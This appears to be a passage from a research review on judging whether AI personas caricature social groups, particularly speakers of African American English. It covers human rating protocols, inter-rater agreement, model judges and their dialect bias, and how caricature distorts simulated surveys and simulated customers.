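People who use the variety are the obvious judges, but they disagree. Most AAE speakers in Basoah's study preferred standard English, but 30% chose the AAE agent. One said its answers "felt more like me talking". A researcher who recruited only three or four people could easily have missed one of these preferences.

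Race is a poor test of who can judge AAE, since race and use of the dialect don't always match. Basoah and colleagues recruited Black participants, then asked how often they used AAE, how well they understood it and whether they would say some example phrases. Finch and colleagues also asked about childhood, years of use and the situations in which people used it. Such questions are a better way to find competent judges of the dialect, although a white speaker of AAE may react differently to an insult aimed at Black people than a Black speaker would.

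Region matters because AAE is a group of related dialects. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of software that detects emotions, covers only Los Angeles for this reason. Basoah and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have called a phrase fake because people in their own region don't use it. For example, a judge from Atlanta could wrongly call a phrase fake when a persona from Oakland uses it.

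Age could matter in the same way, particularly for slang. Finch's judges were all students, and 62% of the AAE speakers in Basoah's main analysis were under 35. Neither study reports its results by region or age, so we can't tell how much either factor affects the judgments.

A trained linguist who didn't grow up speaking AAE can check whether habitual "be" is in the right place, but judging whether a reply would sound natural to a speaker is harder. De Timmerman and colleagues had one linguist compare 200 pairs of model-written turns from conversations in AAE, without saying which model wrote which. The linguist declared a tie in 31% of the pairs and chose the longer turn in 72% of the rest, possibly because longer replies seemed more conversational. No AAE speakers were available to check these choices, which the researchers list as a limitation.

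The perceived identity of the speaker can also change a judgment, as it did when Rubin's students heard an Asian accent that wasn't there. Participants in both chatbot experiments knew they were judging a machine. One of Basoah's participants disliked the idea of AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black", and improving the AI's grammar would not address that objection. Neither experiment tested how the same person would judge the same words from a Black speaker.

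### A rating protocol

A researcher could avoid most of these problems with two rounds of rating.

1. **Recruit speakers of the variety.** Screen them by how they use it, and record their age, region and race. If the persona is a 60-year-old from Detroit, include older people from Detroit.
2. **Mix the sources.** Collect persona outputs, texts by real speakers on the same subjects and standard English versions. Keep the lengths similar and remove any labels.
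3. **Ask about authenticity first.** A suitable question is "Could someone who talks this way have written this?" Raters should also mark any words that sound wrong.
4. **Reveal the setting.** Tell the raters that a chatbot wrote the text for a survey, a bank or a companion app. To measure the effect of the speaker's identity, tell a randomly chosen half that a person from the group wrote it.
5. **Ask about appropriateness and offense separately.** "Would you want this here?" and "Does this make fun of people who talk this way?" are different questions.
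6. **Show a batch.** Let each rater read ten replies by one persona before giving a final verdict, because one "Fa sho" may be charming and five may not.

The real speakers' texts in the second step serve as a control. If raters call those texts "improper" as often as the model's, they object to the dialect rather than the imitation. Outsiders could also rate the same material. Texts that outsiders find authentic but speakers reject would be good candidates for examples of a mock register.

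Three raters per text are too few to detect offense reliably. If 20% of speakers would find a reply insulting, there is a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that none of three randomly chosen raters would. With ten raters, the chance falls to 11%. Taking a majority vote would lose most of the benefit of adding raters, because a reply that insults one speaker in five would nearly always pass. It is better to report the share of raters who object.

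#### Measuring agreement

Researchers should also report how much the raters agree. Finch and colleagues had two people rate at least half of the conversations but don't give a figure for agreement. Basoah and colleagues don't give one for their participants' comments, which three of the researchers coded. They do require four out of five people to identify a phrase as AAE, but this shows agreement only about which dialect the phrase resembles.

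The share of identical ratings is a misleading measure when offense is rare. Suppose two raters each call 10 of 100 replies mocking, but only 4 of those are the same replies. They agree on these 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 88%. If each had flagged 10 replies at random, they would still have agreed 82% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

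kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the agreement corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With more than two raters or missing ratings, researchers can use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

When raters disagree about grammar, it is usually because the instructions were unclear or some raters don't know the dialect well. Disagreement about offense, however, may itself be a finding. If most raters under 30 enjoy a persona's slang and most over 60 feel mocked by it, training them to agree would hide the difference, so the researcher should report the two groups separately.

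## Automated judges and a combined test on hard cases

Asking ten speakers of a variety to rate every reply is slow and expensive, so developers checking thousands of persona outputs usually use software. Some programs measure style by counting characters and words. In other cases, a language model grades the replies, and researchers call such a model a judge.

### Measuring style without a judge

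Konnelly and colleagues wanted a way to measure how faithfully a model plays a persona that didn't rely on a judge. They described eight types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a busy multitasker, in two ways. The conventional version uses adjectives, a description and example phrases. The other version sets a level (none, low, medium or high) for each of eight features of style, such as hedges and filler words, and lists what the customer must and must not do. Ten model setups, one of them using speech, then played the customers in conversations with five customer-service bots.

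One of their measures comes from authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. A program reduces the customer's side of each conversation to a profile of its short character sequences, which mostly reflect spelling, word endings and function words such as "the". It then compares the profiles in pairs. The resulting AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. A score of 0.5 means the measure does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the personas perfectly.

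The other measure is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. If, by their descriptions, the anxious inquirer should hedge most and the tech-savvy expert least, tau measures how closely the outputs follow that order. It is 1 for the specified order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse.

| Model | AUC, conventional | AUC, style levels | Correlation, conventional | Correlation, style levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
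| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.651 | 0.315 | 0.604 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.153 | 0.573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.517 | 0.612 | 0.368 | 0.521 |
| GPT-4o Realtime (speech) | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.255 | 0.489 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.483 | 0.593 | 0.194 | 0.428 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high effort | 0.481 | 0.482 | −0.041 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.403 | 0.426 | −0.089 | −0.065 |
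| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low effort | 0.408 | 0.423 | −0.042 | −0.032 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Specifying style levels clearly helped six of the ten setups and did almost nothing for Google's models. More capable models weren't always better at role-playing, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5 on both measures.

The study design probably explains the scores below 0.5, which seem to show that a persona resembles itself less than it resembles other personas. Each persona went through the same five scenarios once, so two conversations by one persona never share a scenario, while one in five pairs from different personas do. This imbalance lowers the score, although Konnelly and colleagues say that topic cancels out of the comparison. If the scenario alone determined which conversations looked alike, the AUC would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, which is close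 to the lowest values in the table. The comparison between the two kinds of description still holds, because the imbalance affects both.

Konnelly and colleagues warn that a persona can match its specified style without sounding natural. Some models reduced politeness to a repeated "Thank you so much!" and hesitation to an "um" at the start of a sentence. The rank correlation can't detect this or exaggeration. If three personas should use "um" at low, medium and high rates, the correlation is 1 whether they say it 1, 2 and 3 times per hundred words or 5, 20 and 60 times.

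### Distinctive or exaggerated?

A high AUC is also ambiguous, because a good caricature is easy to recognize. If a persona says "yo" in every reply, its replies will closely resemble one another and differ from nearly everyone else's. In Konnelly and colleagues' results, the measure favored conspicuous styles. The anxious inquirer, with her many hedges and apologies, was among the easiest customers to identify in the models that followed the style levels. The busy multitasker and the tech-savvy expert, whose styles consist mainly of leaving things out, scored no better than chance in any model. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a persona may therefore choose the caricature.

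Comparing the score with a human one makes it more useful. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, used a similar authorship test but took points off for being either less or more distinctive than real people in conversation:

similarity = 1 − |simulated score − human score| / human score

The small model Qwen3 1.7B lost points because its personas were more distinct than the human speakers. The same scoring applied to persona facts. If a search program correctly matched conversations with persona descriptions more often than it did for human conversations, the personas were probably announcing themselves with lines like "As a teacher, I...".

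The formula discards whether a simulation scores above or below people, which matters for detecting caricature. If people score 0.70, simulations that score 0.84 and 0.56 both get a similarity of 0.80, although only the 0.84 suggests exaggeration. A researcher should therefore report the direction as well. The human conversations came from PersonaChat, in which people chatted in character from short assigned profiles. To check a persona of a social group, a researcher would need conversations in which members of the group speak for themselves.

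### Can a model judge role-play?

A language model can take meaning and context into account, which a character count can't. But Konnelly and colleagues are wary of model judges, partly because models do worse than people on *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of recognizing roles. The test shows two turns of dialogue, mostly from novels, and asks which of several characters spoke second. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 68.8% right, while twenty volunteers averaged 90.8%.

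Konnelly and colleagues quote the figures accurately, but the models and the people answered different sets of questions. The models answered 28,565 items, chosen because another model, Qwen-max, had assigned the right answer a confidence of 50% or less. Each volunteer answered 50 items, sampled from those that the model DeepSeek-R1 had answered confidently but incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison conservative, since the volunteers did well on items that were hard for a strong model. But such items can be easy for people, and nobody measured how people do on the full set.

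Some items also look faulty. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates. Another, as printed, marks Tywin Lannister as the right answer, although its explanation argues for his son Tyrion. The results show that models from 2025 missed clues people found obvious, but they don't establish that people are 22 percentage points better.

One error is more relevant to caricature than the averages are. Harry Potter wonders to himself why Ron doesn't understand him, and Ron then tells him that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only a 10% probability that Ron was the speaker, partly because the line's measured tone didn't match his "typically more reactive style". A judge that marked down genuine lines from social groups for being atypical would penalize realistic personas and reward caricatures.

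On some tasks, newer judges agree with people almost as much as people agree with each other. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), GPT-5 mini rated whether chatbots had broken the rules of their assigned roles. It agreed with people on 76.1% of ratings, while people agreed with each other on 77.0%. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.88.

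Other results are less encouraging. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell which responses fit a personality profile. By its strictest measure, GPT-5.4 scored 97% on the easy version and 44.6% on the hard one. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge and one of the researchers rated how well models followed instructions while in a role, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.44. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) notes that there is no established best practice for using model judges in role-play.

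None of these studies tested whether a judge can recognize a demeaning portrayal of a social group. That is probably harder than spotting a broken rule, because the rule is in the judge's instructions, while a mock register depends on an image of the group that may not appear in the text.

Models look more promising when the question is narrow. De Timmerman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning to find features of African American English (AAE) in transcripts, and its precision depended on the instructions. Precision was 0.74 with instructions they had finalized by hand, and rose to 0.85 when they told the model that it was flagging too much and had it write its own instructions.

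Even a good detector can be a poor training target. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) built a detector for 135 dialect features and used its scores as part of the reward when training models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. The training method that optimized this reward most aggressively produced texts that neither people nor model judges found the most dialectal, and a separate linguistic analysis found the fewest recognizable dialect markers in them. A developer who trains a persona on a detector's scores therefore needs a different test to check the result.

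### Prejudice against the dialect itself

A judge that rates AAE badly in general will flag respectful uses of it along with mocking ones. The best-known evidence of this bias in language models comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which researchers present the same content in two dialects and ask what the speaker is like. They gave models texts in AAE and Standard English, including pairs with the same meaning, and measured how likely the models were to describe each speaker with various adjectives.

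*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models linked AAE with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models gave more favorable descriptions when the prompt named the speaker's race, and training with human feedback widened this gap. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the gap was especially clear in newer models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer therefore can't rule out prejudice in a judge by asking it directly about Black people.

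Older programs for detecting toxic language had a similar problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research by Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in AAE. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

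The people who labeled the training data are part of the cause. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Sap and colleagues (2022) later found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A judge trained on those annotators' labels could flag ordinary AAE and miss mockery.

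#### What newer studies show

Abdullah and Orji repeated the matched-guise test on ten open models, using 260 sentences and adjectives that matter in housing, such as "reliable" and "shady". Negative adjectives became about 17% more likely on average when a sentence was in AAE. All ten models showed this pattern when the test concerned a possible roommate. But the effect was small (Cohen's d of 0.18) and only modestly larger than the effect of trivial changes, such as replacing a person who likes red with one who likes blue. For a roommate, AAE made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely, which doesn't look like a coherent prejudice.

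Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested something closer to what a judge does. They had three models rate 2,019 tweets in AAE and their Standard English versions on twelve traits. All three rated the AAE versions as less articulate, with a medium effect size of about 0.6 to 0.7. The differences generally grew when a model saw both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. Many judges compare two replies, so grading each reply separately may reduce the bias, though it won't remove it.

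Part of the gap may reflect tidiness, because the AAE versions were original tweets, while paid annotators wrote the Standard English versions, probably with more care. Naming the dialect didn't help, and in side-by-side comparisons it made the differences larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. In Hofmann and colleagues' work, by contrast, naming the speaker's race had produced kinder descriptions.

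Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so a developer who wants to use one as a judge should check it first. One way is to give it harmless AAE texts by real speakers and careful Standard English versions of them, then compare how often it labels the texts in each set as mocking.

### When mockery is rare

Like a detector for a rare dialect feature, even an unbiased judge will raise many false alarms if few outputs are mocking. Suppose 5% of a developer's 1,000 persona outputs are mocking. The judge has a sensitivity (recall) of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning it passes 90% of the harmless outputs.

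| | Mocking | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged outputs, or 30%, are mocking. Catching every mocking output would raise that share only to 34%, because the 95 false alarms would remain. Increasing specificity to 99% would raise the share to about 81%. A developer who can improve either sensitivity or specificity, but not both, should usually work on specificity.

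If the judge is prejudiced against AAE, it raises more false alarms. Suppose 400 of the harmless outputs are in good AAE, and the judge flags 20% of those but still 10% of the other harmless outputs. It now raises 135 false alarms, 80 of them on good AAE. If the developer deletes everything the judge flags, this removes 40 mocking replies but also 80 good ones in AAE.

A judge this inaccurate can still be useful for narrowing down what people need to read. Raters could look at the 135 flagged outputs instead of all 1,000, plus a sample of the rest to estimate how many the judge missed. The judge can also estimate how common mockery is in a batch, provided the developer knows its error rates:

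mocking share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

With the unbiased judge, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or the correct 5%. With the prejudiced judge, the flagged share is 0.175. A developer who still assumed a false alarm rate of 10% would estimate 11%, more than double the true figure.

### Five hard cases

The following outputs are invented, and none of them contains an insult.

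1. A persona who speaks AAE describes her trip to work: "The 14 be late on Mondays, so I ain't wait for it today. I walked."
2. A young Black persona gives a library's opening hours: "Yo, the library is open until eight on weekdays, fo sho. Bring your card, yo."
3. A Black persona explains how to free up space on a laptop: "As a Black man, I know what it means to make room where there was none. My community's resilience guides every file I keep."
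4. A woman from Pittsburgh asks for an over-the-top line about herself, in Pittsburghese, for her own retirement party: "Yinz know I can't pass a Stillers sign without honkin', n'at."
5. A delivery company with no ties to AAE speakers has its chatbot write to customers: "Your package on the truck. Our drivers be done by six, so you ain't got to wait up."

This table shows what each test would probably find if every output were typical of a hundred similar ones. The embedding score is CoMPosT's measure of exaggeration, dialect counts compare the output with a reference corpus, and the content test compares the output's topics with those that real members of the group raise. An authorship test would probably find all five voices distinctive, so it wouldn't help separate them.

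| Output | Embedding score | Dialect counts | Content | Group raters | Model judge | Can the text settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The late bus | Pass | Pass | Pass | Mostly pass | May flag the dialect | Yes |
| 2. The library | Probably pass | Flag | Pass | Probably flag | Unclear | Yes |
| 3. The laptop | Flag | Pass | Flag | Probably flag | Probably flag | Yes |
| 4. The retirement party | Unclear | Flag | May flag | Flag unless told who asked | Flag unless shown the request | Only with the request |
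| 5. The delivery | Pass | Pass | Pass | Divided once told who sent it | May flag the dialect | No |

The library and laptop replies show why a developer needs more than one test. The library reply stays on topic, so it passes the content test, but it uses "yo" far more often than real speakers would and has none of their grammar. A model judge might or might not flag it. If the judge's instructions ask whether the reply sounds like a young Black man, it may even score the reply higher for the "yo". The laptop reply turns a question about files into a speech about race, but a dialect count would miss this because the reply contains no dialect.

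There is no simple way to combine the tests into one verdict. Suppose the embedding, dialect and content tests each pass 90% of harmless outputs and make their mistakes independently. If the developer flags an output whenever any one test does, only 73% of harmless outputs will pass, leaving 257 false alarms among the 950 in the earlier example. Requiring all three to agree would leave about one false alarm, but it would miss both the library and laptop replies. It is better to keep the results separate and tell the human raters which test flagged each output, since "too much 'yo'" and "off topic" call for different checks.

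In the retirement party case, the tests correctly flag exaggeration, but the woman asked for it. A judge given her request can account for this, although it has to assume that she is from Pittsburgh. Without the request, the same line could be an outsider's joke about how people there talk.

No test based only on text can settle the case of the delivery message. Like the reply about the bus, it has accurate grammar and an ordinary subject, so such a test should treat the two alike. A customer might be bothered that a company with no connection to the people who talk this way has adopted their speech to sell a service. A model judge might flag the message, but if it did so because of the dialect, it would flag the reply about the bus too.

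*TRACE Bench* (2026), a benchmark for role-play, uses the term "evaluation blindness" for a related problem, in which a fixed scoring scheme requires a score even when the dialogue contains no evidence for one. A judge asked to rate the delivery message for respect would produce a number anyway. The judge's instructions should let it answer that the text doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

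The developer would then have to ask the company whether AAE speakers had any say in the lines, who wrote and checked them, and whether customers can choose a different voice. Even with those answers, AAE speakers may disagree about the message. Some may welcome it if speakers of the dialect wrote it and customers can switch it off, while others may not want to hear their dialect from a delivery company at all.

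## What caricature does to simulation-based research

Researchers who run simulated surveys usually publish averages and percentages rather than the personas' sentences. If the personas are caricatures, the exaggeration ends up in those figures, where readers can't see it.

### An invented survey

Suppose a city wants to know whether residents support spending more on buses and opening the library on Sundays. It asks a language model to answer as 100 people under 30 and 100 people over 65 instead of surveying real residents. Each persona rates both proposals from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favor). This table compares the personas' answers with what the real residents would have said. The standard deviation shows how widely answers vary within each age group.

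| | Under 30 | Over 65 | Overall average | Standard deviation within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses, real | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Buses, simulated | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Library, real | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Library, simulated | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The overall averages are right for both questions. On buses, though, the model widens the gap between age groups from 0.4 points to 1.6. Its answers also vary half as much within each age group as the real answers do, so the gap grows from a third of a standard deviation to 2.7 standard deviations. Age explains 3% of the variation in the real answers and 64% in the simulated ones.

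The real age groups don't differ at all on the library, but the older personas keep mentioning lonely Sundays and so lean in favor. Although the gap is only 0.4 points, the simulated answers vary so little that a standard significance test gives a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 that a gap this large would arise by chance. The city would report an age divide that doesn't exist, and adding personas would only make the false result look more certain.

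Checking the overall variation wouldn't reveal much either. The standard deviation of all 200 answers on buses is 1.0 in the simulation and 1.2 in reality, because the wider gap between the groups makes up for most of the variation lost within them.

### The same errors in real surveys

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found the same combination of errors with American political parties. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. One survey had 622 respondents and 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. The table shows each model's result on that survey as a multiple of the human figure, so 1 is a perfect match.

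| | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

The last row means that if you know a persona's view on climate, you can guess its view on veterans' care far better than you could for a real person. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, did worst on every measure. This may be partly because it answered all 14 questions at once, while the other two answered them separately.

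Even after Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match the overall human distribution on every question, the opinions Qwen simulated on unrelated issues were 1.54 times as correlated as people's, and those Gemma simulated were 2.43 times as correlated. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that synthetic respondents also tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

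Simulations can also show an experimental effect that is not found in people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised in 2026 to use Claude Opus 5.5), Park, Zou and colleagues ran five published experiments on 1,052 Americans and on simulations of the same people. In one experiment, the people showed no significant effect (Cohen's d of 0.04), but personas built from demographic details showed a significant one (0.23).

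Across the five experiments, these personas overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2. The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on a simulation that overestimated an effect by this factor would recruit about one sixty-seventh of the people required.

### SimBench

Each of these studies covers one country and a few surveys. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test that combines 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions cover political opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, risky choices and how funny jokes are. For each question, a model predicts what share of a group will choose each answer.

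The score compares the model's error with that of a forecaster who assumes that every answer is equally popular:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split)

The error is the share of responses that would have to move for the prediction to match reality. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, an even split is wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 80% yes is wrong by 10 points and scores 50. A model that predicts 90% scores 0, no better than the even split. (The published scores divide by the even split's average error across a whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people really are evenly split.)

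Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, with 40.8, and ten scored below zero. All of these models are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores varied widely by dataset. It scored 67.2 on a collection of American opinion surveys, 47.8 on surveys from Africa, 19.6 on surveys from Latin America and −38.2 on one set of moral dilemmas.

Hu and colleagues then asked five of the strongest models to predict the answers of particular groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, and compared the scores with those for the general population on the same questions. All five scored lower on the groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The average drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points), followed by political groups (5.0) and religious denominations (4.8), and smallest for gender (1.2). Race wasn't among the ten categories compared. The researchers chose questions on which groups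 disagree, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

The lower scores don't show that the models caricatured these groups. In the example above, predictions of 60% and 80% yes would both score 50, although the first understates the majority and the second exaggerates it. A model that made devout people sound too devout could therefore get the same score as one that made them sound like everyone else.

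SimBench helps explain why simulated groups lack variety. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training helped on questions where most people agree but hurt on those where answers are most evenly divided, which survey researchers tend to care about most.

### Political posts about nine crises

Multiple-choice surveys leave out tone and vocabulary. In *The Algorithmic Caricature*, Gunjan, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan (2026) compared about 1.2 million real posts from Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and YouTube with 567,000 they generated with ChatGPT. The posts were about nine events: the COVID-19 pandemic, the attack on the US Capitol, the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, the midterm elections, the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, a shooting in Utah and the war between the United States and Iran.

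Gunjan and colleagues call these posts "observed" rather than human because some probably came from bots or people using AI. If so, the comparison may understate how much synthetic posts differ from human ones.

They measured sentiment (on a scale from −1 to 1), toxicity (from 0 to 1), length, punctuation and distinctive vocabulary. For sentiment, toxicity and length, they call the difference between the synthetic and observed averages the Caricature Gap. The observed posts had an average sentiment of 0.02, close to neutral, while the synthetic posts were more negative, at −0.22. The difference was largest for the 2024 election (0.07 observed, −0.41 synthetic). On *Roe v. Wade*, the synthetic posts were more positive than the observed ones, possibly because the prompts for that event used formal legal language.

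Toxicity is another case in which an accurate average hid large errors. Across all nine events, average toxicity was 0.082 for observed posts and 0.079 for synthetic ones. But synthetic posts about the 2024 election were nearly four times as toxic as observed ones (0.313 compared with 0.082), while those about the Black Lives Matter protests were barely toxic (0.002 compared with 0.154). Someone who relied on the synthetic posts would wrongly conclude that discussion of the election was more toxic than discussion of the protests.

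Synthetic posts also varied less in length, with a standard deviation of 11 words, compared with 56 for observed posts. The mix of websites probably accounts for some of this difference, since a Reddit comment can be much longer than a tweet. For the protests, the pandemic and *Roe v. Wade*, where all the observed posts came from Twitter, the observed standard deviation was only 1.3 to 1.8 times the synthetic one. Synthetic posts also tended to use abstract or dramatic political language, while observed posts named particular people and used everyday expressions.

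Gunjan and colleagues suggest that the differences are larger for fast-moving, decentralized events than for formal ones such as elections. Their sentiment results don't fit this well, because the two largest gaps were for presidential elections and the protests came sixth. They also studied the public as a whole rather than social groups, so their results can't show whose voices the synthetic posts distorted most.

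### Simulated customers

Companies also use personas to test products. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked whether this works equally well for everyone. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer who asks a shop's AI agent to do things like change an order or return a purchase. They chose 18 of its tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer instead. The agent was always GPT-4o.

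They measured how far the simulation was from reality at each level of difficulty, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to levels at which people completed more tasks:

calibration error = sum over levels of (weight × |success with people − success with simulated users|)

| US customers | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
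| Black speakers of AAE | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The six levels correspond to simulated success rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, so the simulation's average is 50%. A company that relied on the simulation would estimate success almost perfectly for the white customers but overestimate it by more than 10 percentage points for the Black customers. Among AAE speakers over 55, success fell to 33.4%, although that group had only 22 people.

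The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. The study can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because it compared white speakers of one variety with Black speakers of the other. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria didn't differ significantly from those of young Americans, but the simulation was as inaccurate for Indian participants as for young AAE speakers.

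Simulated customers were also easier to deal with. They used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. When the researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the customer for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. A company that tests with simulated users might therefore focus on fixing the agent's mistakes and overlook the confusing requests that real customers make.

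The benchmark used one default customer to stand in for everybody. That customer had no assigned identity, so these errors don't come from caricature. But the obvious remedy, adding a persona prompt for a Black customer who speaks AAE, could replace that problem with a caricature. A test customer who says "yo" in every message wouldn't show how well the agent handles ordinary AAE.

### Where simulation is good enough

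Simulated people can still be useful when the exact numbers don't matter. If fifty personas misread a survey question in the same way, the researcher should probably reword it before paying people to answer it. A company can also test its chatbot with a simulated customer who is unrealistically impatient, and any crash this causes reveals a real fault in the chatbot. Caricature may even help here, because the aim is to find failures rather than to estimate how often they happen.

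Simulations are also fairly good at ranking ideas. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. They held up for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, but they systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A charity choosing three of twenty messages for a proper trial can tolerate this error because it mainly needs the messages in the right order.

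A model may do worse on subjects that pollsters have rarely covered. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a simulated sample came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the result makes sense, because models are trained on thousands of articles about presidential approval but few or none about a new or obscure question.

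In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht distinguishes forecasting from measuring opinion. A forecaster predicts something that will happen, such as the number of votes a candidate gets, and can use any model that works. Someone who measures opinion is trying to find out what people think now. Recht is skeptical of simulated samples but sees nothing wrong with modeling for prediction. On this view, a simulation can help a campaign guess an election result, but it doesn't measure opinion as a poll does. Pew follows a similar rule, and Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that only real people answer its surveys.

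Defenders of simulation mostly agree that it needs checking. Park and colleagues, three of whom co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behavior, say that researchers must validate a simulation against people when they need accurate effect sizes, subgroup effects or distributions of answers. Caricature distorts these figures most. Jacy Reese Anthis is more optimistic about progress, saying in Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements.

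### Do the safeguards work?

CoMPosT found less caricature on specific topics than on general ones, so asking about a particular bus route is better than asking about "transport". But in Bang and colleagues' study, the personas followed the party line even though the surveys asked about particular policies.

**Richer profiles.** A digital twin is a model that answers as a particular person, based on information they provided. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave models people's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then compared the twins' answers with the people's on 164 new outcomes in 19 studies. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, random guesses scored 0.629, personas with only demographic details scored 0.746 and full twins scored 0.748. The full twins were better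 than the demographic personas at ranking people, but their answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with people's answers.

The twins also stayed close to the stereotype. On average, the gap between a twin's answers and those of the person it represented was nearly twice the gap between the twin's answers and those of a persona given only that person's demographic details. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education.

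Having a model invent the extra details may make things worse. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites earlier research in which bias grew as researchers added more model-written material to the personas. In Bang and colleagues' tests, invented life stories and instructions to be diverse reduced the excessive correlations, mainly by making the personas less consistent. People who retook the same survey ten days later switched sides on 8.1% of questions, while Qwen personas with these remedies switched on 15 to 18%. A researcher who simulated two waves of a survey would therefore overestimate how often people change their opinions.

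Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each persona a few lasting disagreements with its party, such as being somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate. On Qwen, this brought the correlation between unrelated opinions down to 1.10 times the human figure and kept the personas almost as consistent as people. The method also adjusts the results to match real survey totals for each party, so it still needs human data.

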